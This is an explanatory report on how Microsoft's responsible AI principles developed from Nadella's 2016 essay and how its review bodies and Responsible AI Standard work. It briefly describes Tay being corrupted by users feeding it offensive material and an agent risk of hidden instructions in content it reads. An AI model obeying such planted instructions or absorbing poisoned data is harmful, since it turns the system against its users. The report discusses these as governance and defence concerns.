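# Microsoft's Responsible AI Principles, from Nadella's 2016 Essay to Their Implementation

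## What Nadella proposed in 2016 and what Microsoft adopted in 2018

Microsoft's responsible AI principles, adopted in 2018, are six commitments on how the company builds and deploys artificial intelligence: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. Microsoft traces them to an essay that its chief executive, Satya Nadella, published in the online magazine Slate in June 2016. The company set up an advisory committee on AI ethics, called Aether, before adopting the principles. It has since added an Office of Responsible AI, which reviews high-impact cases, and the Responsible AI Standard, a rulebook for product teams. What Microsoft promised changed between 2016 and 2018, which matters when judging whether it kept its promise.

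### Tay

In *Microsoft's CEO lays out his 10 Laws of AI*, Boyle (2016) compared the vigor of Microsoft's turn to AI that year to Bill Gates's pivot to the internet in the mid-1990s. Nadella expected people to talk to computers in ordinary language, and chatbots to do much of the work of apps. On 23 March Microsoft's research arm and its Bing search unit released an experimental chatbot named Tay. Twitter users taught it to produce racist, sexist and pornographic remarks, and Microsoft quickly withdrew it, according to NDTV's *Why a Chatbot Creeped Out Microsoft's AI-Focused CEO*. By that Friday the head of research, Peter Lee, had apologized for the "unintended offensive and hurtful tweets", as Vanian reported in *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (2016).

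A week after Tay's release, Nadella gave the opening speech at Build, Microsoft's developer conference. In remarks that the company published as *Satya Nadella and Terry Myerson* (2016), he said that Microsoft would build AI that augments human abilities, build trust into the technology through privacy, transparency and security, and make it inclusive. He said Tay "was not up to this mark" but did not say whether anyone had checked it against these principles before its release.

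By September Nadella had drawn a more technical lesson. He told Quartz that AI must withstand a "corpus attack", just as engineers already build software to withstand a denial-of-service attack, in which an attacker floods a service with traffic. A corpus is the body of text from which a system learns, and an attacker who pollutes it can make the system learn the wrong thing. He also asked whether a company should launch a learning chatbot on a public corpus, or try it on a different one first and watch what happens. He insisted that Tay had been a research project, not a product, but granted that the media no longer made that distinction.

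### The Slate essay

Nadella's essay, "The Partnership of the Future", came out on 28 June 2016. *In the news* (ASU News, 2016) described it as a framework for relationships between humans and AI. Nadella argued that debating whether AI is good or evil was less useful than debating the values of the people and institutions that build it. He then made six demands of AI, which Coppock reprinted in full in *Satya Nadella*.

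In his 2016 essay, Nadella listed six requirements for AI. First, it must assist humanity, which included respecting human autonomy and having robots take over dangerous work such as mining. Second, it must be transparent, so that people know how the technology works and what its rules are. Third, it must maximize efficiency without destroying people's dignity. Here he asked for a wider range of people to take part in design and wrote that the tech industry should not dictate the values of the future. Fourth, it must have "intelligent privacy", meaning protections for personal and group information that earn trust. Fifth, it must have "algorithmic accountability so that humans can undo unintended harm". Sixth, it must guard against bias through representative research, so that nobody can use the wrong heuristics, or rules of thumb, to discriminate.

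Nadella also listed four "musts" for people: empathy, education, creativity, and judgment and accountability. He thought that empathy would be hard to replicate in machines and that societies would have to invest in education to give people the skills to work with AI. On judgment and accountability, Analytics India Magazine's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella rolls out 10 rules* paraphrased him as saying that people may accept a diagnosis or a legal decision from a computer but still expect a human to be ultimately accountable for the outcome.

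Nadella's list did not bind Microsoft to anything. He offered it as principles and goals for industry and society to discuss, as MSPoweruser's *Satya Nadella shares his thoughts on the future of artificial intelligence* noted. Gizmodo's *Microsoft’s CEO Has Come Up With His Own AI Safety Rules* harshly criticized the wording. It compared the list with a paper Google engineers had published earlier that month on safety problems such as avoiding negative side effects, which used a cleaning robot as its running example. The article found Nadella's demands vague and full of jargon, asked what "intelligent" privacy could mean, and considered only the demand on bias clear. The comparison is a little unfair, since the Google paper set out engineering problems and Nadella was writing for the general public. But the complaint is partly right, because it is hard to name a product that would plainly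 fail most of the six.

### The six principles

The 2018 list comes from Microsoft's *The Future Computed* (2018), a book with a foreword by Brad Smith, the company's president and chief legal officer, and Harry Shum, its head of AI and research. Smith and Shum saw the principles as a first step, to be followed by industry best practices and then laws. They called it "unrealistic and even misguided" to think that principles and best practices would be enough without regulation.

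Fairness means that AI systems treat similarly situated people alike, so that everyone with similar symptoms, finances or qualifications gets the same recommendation. Microsoft described several ways AI can lead to unfair treatment. A face-recognition system trained only on adult faces may misread children. A hiring system trained on employment records may favor men for software jobs because most software developers in the records are men. People can also use an accurate prediction unfairly. If a model correctly gives a group of loan applicants a 70 percent risk of default, 30 percent of them would repay. A loan officer who reads the score as "bad credit risk" and rejects the whole group treats those people unfairly.

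Reliability and safety means that a system works as intended in normal conditions, in unexpected ones and under attack. Microsoft illustrated the principle with a research system that helped decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital. The system learned that patients with asthma died of pneumonia less often than others. They did so because hospitals treated them faster and more thoroughly, and a system that acted on the correlation might have kept them out of the hospital. The remedies Microsoft listed included auditing systems in operation, involving subject experts, and planning when and how a system hands control to a person.

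The privacy and security principle requires systems to comply with privacy law, give people control over how their data is used, and protect that data from theft. Microsoft wanted companies to track when and on what terms they collected customer data, and to audit who uses it. Inclusiveness means AI should "empower everyone and engage people". To do this, designers look for barriers that shut people out, especially the one billion people with disabilities.

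Transparency means that people can understand an AI system, especially when it helps make decisions about their lives. Microsoft thought publishing an algorithm would not achieve this, because a deep neural network (a model that learns its own patterns from data) produces no output that would let a person follow those patterns. It recommended that designers describe the system's key elements instead, and consider whether a simpler model would do the job. Accountability means that the people who design and deploy a system answer for how it operates. The book suggested that they look to healthcare and privacy for examples to follow, and to internal review boards for oversight.

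Microsoft called transparency and accountability "foundational" because the other four principles depend on them to be effective. A rejected borrower cannot tell that a credit model was unfair unless someone explains how it reached its result. Even with an explanation, the borrower has no remedy unless some person or company has to act on the complaint. Smith gave similar reasoning in a podcast from Microsoft Research (2020), saying that without transparency people cannot be confident that a company is fulfilling its principles, and that accountability is "the bedrock of them all".

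### Did the first list evolve into the second?

| Nadella's demand, 2016 | Closest principle, 2018 | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Assist humanity | None | The idea survives in the book's text but not as a principle |
| Be transparent | Transparency | More weight on explaining decisions that affect people |
| Maximize efficiency without destroying dignity | Inclusiveness, in part | Wide participation stays; dignity appears in none of the six definitions |
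| Protect privacy intelligently | Privacy and security | Adds legal compliance, data tracking and audits |
| Allow algorithmic accountability | Accountability | From undoing harm to answering for a system |
| Guard against bias | Fairness | From representative research to like treatment of people in like situations |
| No separate demand | Reliability and safety | New as a heading |

In 2020 Microsoft wrote, in *Our approach to responsible AI*, that its 2016 principles "evolved into the six". This is mostly right about their content, since four of the demands in Nadella's numbered list have an obvious successor among the six and a fifth has a partial one. The match is closer if the rest of the essay is included, because there, as MSPoweruser quoted it, Nadella also called for security and for technology that is "inclusive and respectful to everyone".

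The statement explains less about how the company wrote the second list. Smith told Microsoft Research that researchers under Shum and Eric Horvitz had developed the six principles with people in his own part of the company, and that other organizations' work had influenced them to some degree. He did not mention the essay there. In a later account, Microsoft credited Aether with helping to write the principles. Both groups may well have started from Nadella's list, but Microsoft does not explain in any of these accounts what it kept, what it dropped or why.

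The largest loss from Nadella's list in the 2018 principles is "assist humanity", his only demand about what AI is for. *The Future Computed* still says that Microsoft aims to augment human abilities, and under reliability it draws from this the rule that people should decide when to deploy a system and whether to keep using it. Ralph Haupter, then president of Microsoft Asia, set out the six principles in *AI is built on trust* and still ended by saying that the company's AI tools "must assist humanity". But a reviewer can make less use of a sentence in a book or a blog post than of a principle.

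The gap shows in one of the book's own examples, Roxy, a Microsoft-based virtual assistant that Australia's Department of Human Services used to answer questions from its claims officers. Roxy could answer nearly 80 percent of them, and Microsoft expected the officers' workload to fall by about 20 percent. A reviewer can use the six principles to ask whether Roxy's answers are fair, reliable and understandable, but the principles offer little help with the question of what happens to the officers, which Microsoft left to a separate chapter on jobs. Yet Nadella had told Quartz that the first thing he wanted to ask about any Microsoft product was "what is the augmentation, what is the empowerment?"

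Reliability and safety is the main addition in 2018, though Nadella's essay had touched on it by including a line about designing "for the expected and the unexpected" in its demand for algorithmic accountability. Microsoft made the subject its own principle and warned against "malicious data" that someone introduces to change a system's behavior. Tay had this weakness, although the passage does not name Tay. On this point the 2018 list draws more on what Nadella said after Tay than on his essay.

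### Two meanings of accountability

The word "accountability" appears in both lists with different meanings. In the essay it was a property of the technology, which engineers should build so that humans can undo the harm it does. *Microsoft CEO wants accountability for artificial intelligence* reports that Nadella also wanted smart software to let people inspect its inner workings. Engineers can do much to achieve this kind of accountability with a log, an off switch and a procedure for reversing decisions, even if nobody ever takes the blame. In 2018 accountability became a duty of people. This duty applies even when the harm can't be undone, as with a missed cancer diagnosis, because somebody still has to answer for it.

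Nadella had already been moving towards the second meaning, which was present in his demands on humans. In September 2016 he told Quartz that if Microsoft's image-recognition service turned out to be biased, the company had to be accountable for that as it is for bugs, and would retrain the system. He also limited that accountability, saying Microsoft could not know every use its customers would find for such a service and would not act as their "censors". Microsoft reported that he said in London in October 2017, "We need to take accountability for the AI we create."

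On legal liability, Microsoft argued in the same 2018 book that courts should apply negligence law to injuries from AI. That law holds makers responsible for harm from unreasonable practices, so a company that took reasonable care might owe an injured person nothing.

Microsoft later revived the older meaning of accountability alongside the newer one. Smith told Microsoft Research in 2020 that machines must remain accountable to people and that the people who create them must remain accountable to society. In a 2023 report, Microsoft explained accountability as effective human oversight of machines. On its current website, *Principles and approach*, the company asks how oversight can keep humans both "accountable and in control", though a system could meet one of these conditions without the other.

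### The score card

In September 2016, Quartz asked Nadella what concrete steps had followed from his talk of transparent and accountable machines. He said his first job was to lay out principles and make developers conscious of them, as Microsoft had done with user-interface design. He did not want to think of it as "let's keep a score card". This reflects a reasonable worry that good design is hard to reduce to numbers and that a team that fills in a checklist may stop thinking. But without some record, outsiders cannot tell whether a company's engineers have absorbed the principles or the company has only published them.

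Microsoft's position soon shifted. In its 2018 book, Microsoft already asked those who build and use AI to check periodically whether their practices are followed and whether they work. By 2020, Smith was telling Microsoft Research that stating principles is not enough, and that a company also needs policies, standards, training, compliance systems and the ability to "measure and monitor" whether its people are pursuing the principles.

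Readers need evidence that could turn out badly for Microsoft. For fairness, that would be error rates for different groups, compared with a limit the team set before it saw the results. Reliability would require tests under attack and a record of failures after release. Privacy would require audits of who used which data, and inclusiveness would require trials with disabled users. For transparency, Microsoft would need documents that tell customers where a system goes wrong, and for accountability, the name or office of whoever can stop a release. Even a full set of these procedures would not show whether they change anything. The best evidence of that is a product that Microsoft altered, delayed or withdrew because of a principle, especially to its own disadvantage, in a case that outsiders can check.

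## Who reviews Microsoft's AI systems, and how a case is decided

Microsoft employees review the company's AI systems, and senior executives decide the hardest cases. A committee called Aether did the first reviews, but it could only make recommendations. In 2019 the company gave the job of reviewing to a new Office of Responsible AI, and Aether became mainly an adviser on new technology.

### How Aether began

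Microsoft announced Aether in July 2017, together with a new AI research lab. According to TechCentral, the panel would have members from every corporate division and report directly to Nadella. Eric Horvitz, the director of Microsoft's research labs, chaired it. The name stood for "AI and ethics in engineering and research", and Microsoft later added "effects".

Accounts differ on when the Aether Committee was founded. Microsoft's 2020 brochure and *Aether Committee*, a page on Horvitz's website, give 2016. MIT Sloan Management Review's *What Does an AI Ethicist Do?* gives 2017, which has better support. In July 2017, Horvitz wrote in *Faculty Summit 2017 focuses on technical breakthroughs and societal influences* that Microsoft had "recently announced the formation" of the committee, and the page on his website also calls 2017 the committee's first year. Planning may have begun in 2016,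 but none of these accounts describes anything the committee did that year.

Sources also name different founders for the committee. Horvitz's website credits Horvitz and Brad Smith, while Nadella (2018) credited Smith and Harry Shum in *Embracing our future*, an email to all staff. Both may be fair, since Horvitz chaired the committee while Smith and Shum led it at the executive level, according to Axios' *Microsoft out-savvies Google on AI ethics*. By 2019 more than 100 employees belonged to the committee.

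Working groups did much of the work. In 2020 Microsoft listed six, which covered sensitive uses, bias and fairness, explaining AI recommendations, reliability and safety, human-AI interaction, and engineering practices. Some built software, such as Fairlearn, a tool for detecting bias.

The sensitive uses group had the most direct influence on sales and products. In 2017 it proposed criteria for which projects needed a special review before deployment, and then ran those reviews. It took difficult cases to the full committee. When a case raised a new question, the committee gave senior leaders a summary, often with several options and their tradeoffs.

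The leaders then made the decision, so IT Pro's *Can Microsoft's new approach to AI erase the memory of Tay?* described Aether as a non-binding body that could not create or enforce policy. An advisory committee can still matter if executives usually follow its advice, and Horvitz claimed that they had done so at some cost.

### "This committee has teeth"

In April 2018 Horvitz told a conference at Carnegie Mellon University that "this committee has teeth" and that "significant sales have been cut off". He said other sales had gone ahead with written limits, such as a ban on using the technology for face recognition. GeekWire, which reported the speech, noted that he named no customers or applications. When GeekWire asked about the remarks, Microsoft sent a general statement about the committee's purpose.

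CIO Dive put the claim more strongly, writing that Microsoft had "systematically terminated sales" to potential customers that violated its human rights commitments. The outlet later added a clarification that it had updated the article to reflect Horvitz's comments on Microsoft's stance on AI ethics. It also added a Microsoft statement worded much like the one GeekWire received. The clarification does not identify the words that changed, and the updated article still contains the claim about terminated sales. But nothing GeekWire quoted from Horvitz supports the word "systematically".

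Horvitz made the claim in public, and Microsoft did not contradict it in either statement. Nobody outside the company can check how many sales it gave up, what they were worth or whether it would have won them. "Significant" could describe one large contract or several small ones.

### From committee to office

Aether helped set up the Office of Responsible AI in 2019. IT Pro dates the Office to 2018 but also reports that Natasha Crampton had led it since July 2019. Crampton had been Aether's chief counsel. Her office took over Sensitive Use reviews and, with Aether's experts, wrote the Responsible AI Standard. It also trains staff and works on public policy. Crampton described the Office to IT Pro as "the governance complement" to Aether's advisory role. The Office could set rules for the whole company, whereas an engineering team could ignore Aether's advice unless an executive acted on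 it.

Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) describes the present structure. A Responsible AI Council, led by Smith and the chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, meets every quarter to oversee the program. Its members are corporate vice presidents from all areas of the business, including engineering and sales. Leaders in each division put policy changes into practice, with help from "champions" in the product groups. The program's leaders report regularly to the board's Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee. According to Microsoft's training material, the Senior Leadership Team makes the final decision on the most sensitive and novel cases.

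Champions are the reviewers an engineer is most likely to meet. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI*, they advise product teams and review Impact Assessments, the forms in which teams record a system's uses and possible harms. Their own leaders nominate them, and they do the job on top of a full-time role. Microsoft wants them to focus on "informing decision-makers, instead of policing". This is a sensible way to spread knowledge, since champions understand the products they advise on, but it is less suited to stopping a bad release because a champion who objects may be holding up something their own managers want to ship.

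Aether probably still operates in 2026, though the evidence is thin. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) lists it among the teams that help identify, measure and manage AI risks. A year later, the company's description of its governance structure covers the Council, the division leaders, the champions and the board committee, but not Aether. The main evidence for its current role is the undated page on Horvitz's website, which was online in August 2026 and describes the committee in the present tense.

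That page describes Aether as an adviser to senior leaders, the Office and engineering teams on new questions. Aether organizes "Laser studies", in which experts from across the company spend weeks or months examining a potentially disruptive technology. Two of these covered the coding assistant GitHub Copilot and OpenAI's language model GPT-4, months before their general release. The Office now does similar work. In 2025 it started an Emerging Technologies program to examine capabilities such as long-term memory and computer use by agents before the company has a formal policy on them.

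### One case from request to decision

A project needs a Sensitive Use review if its foreseeable use or misuse meets any of these criteria, for which Microsoft gives an example each:

- It could have a consequential impact on a person's legal status or life opportunities. A system that prioritizes access to healthcare would qualify.
- It could cause significant physical or psychological injury, as a safety alert system in a factory might if it failed.
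- It could restrict or undermine human rights. One example is a camera system in public spaces that could limit people's right to assemble.

*Put responsible AI frameworks in action*, a Microsoft training module, describes how a real case went through the review process. In the module, the criteria are in an older wording and Aether reviews the harder cases, so the process may be different for a team today.

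A law enforcement agency wanted Microsoft to develop a face-recognition system to check drivers' identities at traffic stops, speed up check-in at prisons, and verify prisoners' identities as they moved around inside. A Microsoft employee submitted all three uses through a central tool, which sends such reports to the local champion. The champion assessed the risks with the Office, the account teams and the customer. Champions also look for earlier decisions on similar cases at this stage. All three uses then went to Aether's sensitive uses group. According to Microsoft, the group decided on them itself, though it could have referred them to the full committee, and they could have gone from there to the Senior Leadership Team.

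The group would not support the traffic stops. It thought the technology was too immature for anyone to contain the harm from its mistakes. Police could arrest a driver whom the system had misidentified, and such systems misidentify women and minorities more often. The group allowed a trial of the two prison uses, on the condition that people kept control of the system, the customer trained its staff, and the two sides shared feedback. The customer also had to come back to Microsoft before using the system for anything else. Microsoft explained its objections to the traffic stops, and the customer "decided not to pursue that scenario".

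This example is more useful than Horvitz's statement because it includes reasons and distinguishes between uses that a simple yes or no would have treated alike. The customer and the technology were the same in all three uses, but a prison is a far more controlled setting than a roadside.

Smith described a very similar case at Stanford University in April 2019. He said that Microsoft had refused to put face recognition in the cars and body cameras of a California law enforcement agency, as reported in The Star's *Microsoft turned down facial-recognition sales on human rights concerns* (2019). The agency wanted to scan everyone it pulled over, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft has turned down California agency and foreign government contracts*. Smith was concerned that officers would hold innocent women and minorities for questioning more often, because the system had been trained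 mostly on pictures of white men. Weiss (2019) added that Microsoft did sell the technology to an American prison. The company had also refused to supply a system for the capital of a country that the nonprofit Freedom House rates as not free.

The California request and the training case may well be the same, but none of these accounts connects them. If they are the same case, the accounts differ on how the plan ended. Smith said Microsoft refused, while in the module the customer gave up the idea after hearing Microsoft's objections. Smith would not name the agency, so outsiders cannot ask it what happened.

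### Counts and outcomes

Microsoft has processed more than 1,900 Sensitive Use submissions since 2019, more than 450 of them between July 2025 and June 2026. Over 30 percent of that year's cases involved agents or other AI that acts with some autonomy, and nearly 30 percent involved systems built for particular customers. In the same twelve months, nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features went through a separate pre-release review.

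That second figure is almost 50 reviews a week, and they probably vary a lot in depth. Employees answer a small set of factual questions, and software then directs them to the requirements for their project. This lets experts spend more time on risky releases, but it also means a simple feature and a powerful new model can each count as one review.

These numbers are good evidence that people use the process. They don't show what it changes, because the count would be 450 whether reviewers approved every case or refused half of them. Microsoft breaks the Sensitive Use cases down by technology and industry, but not by result. Even a refusal rate would be hard to interpret, because a low one might mean that reviewers are lenient or that teams drop their worst ideas before submitting them. It would help more to know how many projects reviewers approved unchanged, approved with conditions or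 refused, and how many the teams or customers withdrew.

Microsoft has disclosed the results of some cases. One concerned Custom Neural Voice, software that can copy a person's voice from a short sample. Crampton told Reuters that the Sensitive Uses panel debated it for more than two years and consulted Smith before approving it, NDTV reported in 2021. In slides from 2022, Horvitz listed fraud and impersonation among the panel's concerns and wrote that the review led to policies and controls on the software's use. The case is some of the best evidence that reviewers can hold back a working product for a long time, even at a real cost to the company.

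The same slides summarize Aether's study of GitHub Copilot. The study identified security vulnerabilities, leaks of information, offensive content, and programmers relying on the tool too much. It led to more than 30 requests, though the slides do not show how many the product team met. Horvitz credited the study with new safety features and intensive monitoring.

A more recent case is Copilot Cowork, an agent that can send emails and manage calendars for office workers. One of the reviewers' concerns was that someone could take control of the agent by hiding instructions in material it reads. Cowork now asks before it sends or modifies anything, unless the user has already given permission, and it refuses to evaluate individual employees' performance. Microsoft does not explain which of these safeguards the reviewers asked for and which the product team had already planned.

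The easiest decision for outsiders to check is from June 2020, when Smith announced that Microsoft would not sell face recognition to US police departments until the country had a national law governing it, "grounded in human rights". *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police from using its facial-recognition* (Vanian, 2020) reported that Amazon had announced a one-year halt the day before and that IBM had stopped its own sales earlier that week. Microsoft publicly gave up possible sales, but it is hard to credit the review process for this because its competitors had acted first.

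### Outside studies of Aether

Few outsiders have studied the committee closely. The World Economic Forum and the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics examined Microsoft's governance model and impact assessment tools in a joint case study, which the center describes in *Designing Durable Values*. Axios compared Microsoft with Google in 2019, after Google appointed an outside advisory board and disbanded it a week later amid protests. Axios found Microsoft more systematic, but praised the company's "political savvy" rather than the effect on products.

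Jessica Cussins Newman of UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity studied Aether in more detail in *Decision Points in AI Governance* (2020). According to VentureBeat, she found that the committee had helped write internal policy on Defense Department contracts and determine policy on face recognition in a federal prison. She counted seven working groups, one more than Microsoft listed that year. She thought the case showed that companies need ethical leadership from the top. Wright described another of her findings in *Research summary* (2020), a phone line called Ask-AETHER that employees in any department could use to raise concerns. The committee wrote up these concerns for senior management.

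Newman drew partly on interviews with company leaders, including Horvitz, so her study is better evidence of how Aether worked than of whether it changed decisions. Wright concluded that the committee's true impact was "still to be seen". The doubts centered on a $10 billion contract to rebuild the Defense Department's cloud computing, which Microsoft won in 2019. Aether never published an objection, although it apparently raised a policy concern at an executive retreat that year.

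Microsoft answered that its principles do not rule out military work, as long as the system is safe, reliable and accountable. This is a fair reading of the six principles, which do not include Nadella's demand that AI assist humanity. A reviewer who doubts that Microsoft should build a military system at all has to rely mainly on the human rights criterion.

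## What the Responsible AI Standard requires of a product team

Microsoft has produced three versions of the Responsible AI Standard, in 2019, 2022 and 2026. The 2022 version is the best guide to how much the company asks of its teams, because it is the only one Microsoft appears to have published in full.

### Why Microsoft replaced the 2019 version

Microsoft launched the first version of the standard internally in the fall of 2019. It later concluded that this draft was vague, according to *Ethical AI 2.0*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Microsoft announced version 2 as "much more actionable and concrete". Version 2 took a year, and Microsoft credits a core group of more than 30 people with writing it, including research scientists, lawyers, designers and engineers.

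Microsoft also drew on problems with its own products, above all in speech recognition. *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke et al., March 2020) tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on about 20 hours of recorded interviews with 73 Black and 42 white speakers from five US cities. The study matched the recordings by age and gender. The error rate was the number of words a system got wrong, left out or added, as a share of the words spoken. It averaged 35 percent for Black speakers and 19 percent for white speakers. Microsoft's system did best, but its rates were still 27 and 15 percent.

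The gap was just as large when Black and white speakers said identical phrases, so the researchers attributed it to the part of the systems that processes sound rather than the part that predicts which words are likely. The Black speakers lived in the eastern United States and the white speakers in California, so region may explain part of the gap.

Microsoft concluded that its pre-release testing had not adequately accounted for how people from different backgrounds and regions speak. It brought in a sociolinguist and set out to collect more varied recordings, which raised the question of how to do so respectfully. Microsoft wrote that the Standard "records the pattern we followed" in making these changes. The announcement gives no new error rates, so readers can't tell how far the gap narrowed.

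### Seventeen goals

Version 2 divides the six principles into 17 goals. Each goal describes an outcome in a sentence, and most have numbered requirements, the steps a team must take. Microsoft (2022) also recommends tools, such as Fairlearn, for some steps.

| Principle | Goals | Numbered requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability | Impact assessment; oversight of significant adverse impacts; fitness for purpose; data governance; human oversight and control | 26 |
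| Transparency | Intelligibility for decision making; communication to stakeholders; disclosure of AI interaction | 14 |
| Fairness | Quality of service; allocation of resources and opportunities; minimizing stereotyping, demeaning and erasing outputs | 25 |
| Reliability and safety | Reliability and safety guidance; failures and remediations; ongoing monitoring | 22 |
| Privacy and security | Compliance with the Privacy Standard; compliance with the Security Policy | 0 |
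| Inclusiveness | Compliance with the Accessibility Standards | 0 |

Nine of the goals apply to every AI system, and whether the rest apply depends on what the system does. The goal on allocating resources, for example, covers only systems that directly affect access to finance, education, employment, healthcare, housing, insurance or social welfare.

For privacy, security and inclusiveness, the Standard only refers teams to other internal policies. This need not weaken the rules, since a company has good reason not to write its security rules twice, but readers can't tell from the Standard what those policies require of an AI system. The Standard also narrows inclusiveness from the principle of engaging everyone to a goal about accessibility. Its fairness section covers some of what is missing by requiring teams to consider marginalized groups.

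### Before development starts

Suppose a team wants to sell a speech-to-text service to other companies. Its first task is the Impact Assessment, which it should complete early, typically while defining the product. In the template that Microsoft (2022) released with the Standard, the team lists the system's intended uses, including who will use it, for what task and where. One intended use could be captioning a company's meetings, and another could be transcribing calls to a bank.

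For each use, the team lists the people affected and how the system could help or harm them. It rates how complex the task and the setting are. It then picks one of five descriptions of the role people will play, which range from fixing problems after an alert to approving every output before the system proceeds. Elsewhere in the form, the team records unsupported uses, likely failures, possible misuse and the data the system needs.

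The team then gathers all the harms in one table and matches them to goals in the Standard where it can. If it decides that a fairness or transparency goal does not apply, it has to explain why. This is one of the better features of the form, because a reviewer can then challenge the team's reason.

Reviewers must approve the assessment before development begins. The Standard lets each organization within Microsoft choose its own reviewers. The template sets a low minimum for review, saying that the "PM" (a product or program manager) should verify that the form is complete. Approval may therefore be much more independent in some divisions than in others. The team must update the assessment at least once a year, and whenever it adds an intended use or moves to a new release stage.

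The team uses the same form to check for Sensitive Uses. If the use or misuse of the system could meet one of the criteria, the team reports it to the Office of Responsible AI for review. Meeting captions probably would not qualify, but transcripts used in hiring decisions could, because they might affect someone's access to employment. The team also checks for Restricted Uses, which the law or company policy limits.

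### Release criteria, testing and the Transparency Note

The team next sets its Responsible Release Criteria. Under the goal on fitness for purpose (A3), it chooses targets for performance and for different types of error. For reliability (RS1), it sets an acceptable error rate and the conditions in which that rate should hold. A speech team might specify how much background noise the service can handle and how many words it may get wrong at noise levels up to that limit.

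Some tests, such as the one for the human oversight goal (A5), need human participants. The team uses a near-release version of the system to check whether the people in charge of it can do their job in realistic conditions, including knowing when and how to interrupt or override the system.

The goal on stereotyping and demeaning outputs (F3) has no release criteria. A team must plan and run tests, reconsider its design and tell customers about the risks, but it does not have to state what level of harm would be too much. Microsoft acknowledged that methods for reducing these harms were less advanced than those for other kinds of unfairness. F3 covers systems that describe or depict people, so the omission became more serious within months, as chatbots and image generators reached the general public.

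Since other companies will build on the speech service, it counts as a platform service and needs a Transparency Note. In the note, the team tells customers what the service can do, which uses the team intended, where the service falls short and how accurate it is. The team must also describe how far the test results apply to uses it did not test. For other products, teams must document the same information but don't have to use this format. Teams review these documents every year, and whenever uses, functions or the evidence on performance change.

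### Goal F1 in a worked example

Goal F1 is to provide similar quality of service across demographic groups. The team first identifies groups that may get worse service, including groups defined by a combination of factors, such as older women from one region. The team then checks whether its data represents these groups and collects more data where it does not. This example compares two groups, A and B, and all its figures are invented.

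| Invented figures | Group A accuracy | Group B accuracy | Gap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team's limits | At least 85% | At least 85% | At most 5 points | |
| First test | 93% | 84% | 9 points | Misses both limits |
| After retraining | 94% | 88% | 6 points | Meets the minimum, misses the gap limit |

Under **F1.4**, the team must set a maximum difference between groups and may also set a minimum for all of them. Under **F1.5**, the team tests the system against those limits. The system fails both, because group B is one point below the minimum and the gap between groups is four points over the maximum.

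**F1.6** requires the team to reconsider its design, including the training data and algorithm. Microsoft concedes there that it is "seldom clear" how to balance a smaller gap against other aspects of performance, and tells teams to consult their attorney. In this example, the team retrains the system with more recordings of group B, which brings the group above the minimum but leaves the gap one point over the limit.

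**F1.7** requires the team to document any "justifiable factors" behind the remaining gap, such as background noise. Reviewers should examine these closely. Noise is a fair explanation if group B's test recordings happened to come from noisier rooms, but if the group's members tend to work in noisier places, they will still get worse service every day.

Under F1.8, the team records its results and decides how often to repeat the test. Under F1.9, it must then tell customers in the Transparency Note that the gap between the groups may exceed its limit, and why. After that, nothing in F1 prevents the team from releasing the service with a six-point gap.

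The result also depends on how the team measures the gap. The error rate fell from 16 percent to 12 percent for group B and from 7 percent to 6 percent for group A, but group B's rate is still twice group A's. F1.4 allows either an absolute or a relative limit. A team that capped the ratio of error rates at 1.5 would still be far from meeting its limit, while a team that allowed a 10-point gap in accuracy would have met its limit before any retraining.

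The error rates that Koenecke and colleagues found for Microsoft correspond to roughly 85 percent accuracy for white speakers and 73 percent for Black speakers. With the invented limits, the team would have caught that 12-point gap, as long as it had tested Black speakers as a separate group. This is an improvement on 2020, when Microsoft learned of the problem from an academic study.

### How far the rules bind

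Teams set their own thresholds, which is reasonable because no single error rate suits both meeting captions and medical dictation. But this approach depends heavily on reviewers noticing when a team has chosen a limit it knows it can meet.

When a system misses its criteria, the team usually has to make a plan. Under A5.7 (human oversight) and T1.6 (intelligibility), the team consults its reviewers and documents how it will manage the gap "until it can be closed". If the system is a Sensitive Use, it also consults the Office of Responsible AI. Neither rule stops a release automatically. Goal F1 doesn't require this consultation or plan. RS3.6 requires a plan when a system no longer meets a target, but the wording fits a system that got worse after release better than one that never met the target. The speech team's most likely obligation is under RS3.9, which requires teams to escalate unresolved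 issues to the Office.

The Office has more power over Sensitive Uses that need stricter quality control. Under RS3.4, if a system fails the criteria required for such a use, the Office decides how to proceed. RS3.4 also requires teams to document any changes to the criteria, so the Office could presumably relax them or refuse the use.

The strongest provisions are A3.7 and RS3.7, which apply when evidence shows that a system is not fit for an intended use. The team must then do one of three things: remove that use from its customer materials and alert current customers, act to close the gap, or discontinue the system. It must also publish corrected documentation. These rules apply for as long as the system is in use. However, since only one of the three responses is required, a team can comply by working on a fix while customers keep using the system as before. The public text does not specify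 who decides whether the evidence shows a system is unfit, and it sets no penalty for a team that ignores the rules.

Several requirements also prepare a team to respond quickly to problems. Before release, the team must plan how it would roll the system back or turn features off, and document how long each would take. It must also give customers and the public ways to report problems, and keep repeating many of its pre-release tests after release.

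Microsoft applied the fitness rules to one of its own products when it published them. In June 2022 it announced that Azure Face, its facial analysis service, would stop inferring people's emotional states, gender, age, smile, facial hair, hair and makeup. It gave three reasons for ending emotion inference: scientists do not agree on the definition of "emotions", the inferences may not hold across regions and demographic groups, and they raise privacy concerns. *Ethical AI 2.0* reports that new customers lost the features immediately, while existing customers could keep using them until June 2023. Microsoft also restricted its face recognition services to approved customers and a set of predefined uses.

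Microsoft's removal of features that customers were already using is good evidence that the Standard can change a product, and anyone with access to the service could check that the features were gone. The link to the Standard comes from Microsoft's own account, but it is plausible, because a system that claims to detect emotions can't be fit for purpose if experts disagree on what it should detect. However, Microsoft ruled out only "open-ended" access to emotion inference, which left room for narrower uses, and it promised only to analyze its other emotion-detecting systems carefully.

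### The 2026 redesign

Microsoft designed version 2 of the Standard before generative AI became a large part of its business. In 2023 it added requirements for generative AI based on the Standard, and in 2024 and 2025 it issued guidance on newer capabilities. The redesigned Standard brings these additions together. Microsoft described it in its 2026 transparency report, published at the start of September (Mitchell, 2026, *Microsoft revamps responsible AI rules amid agentic risks*). More than 80 employees from over 30 teams worked on the redesign, and the company checked it against more than 100 enacted and proposed laws.

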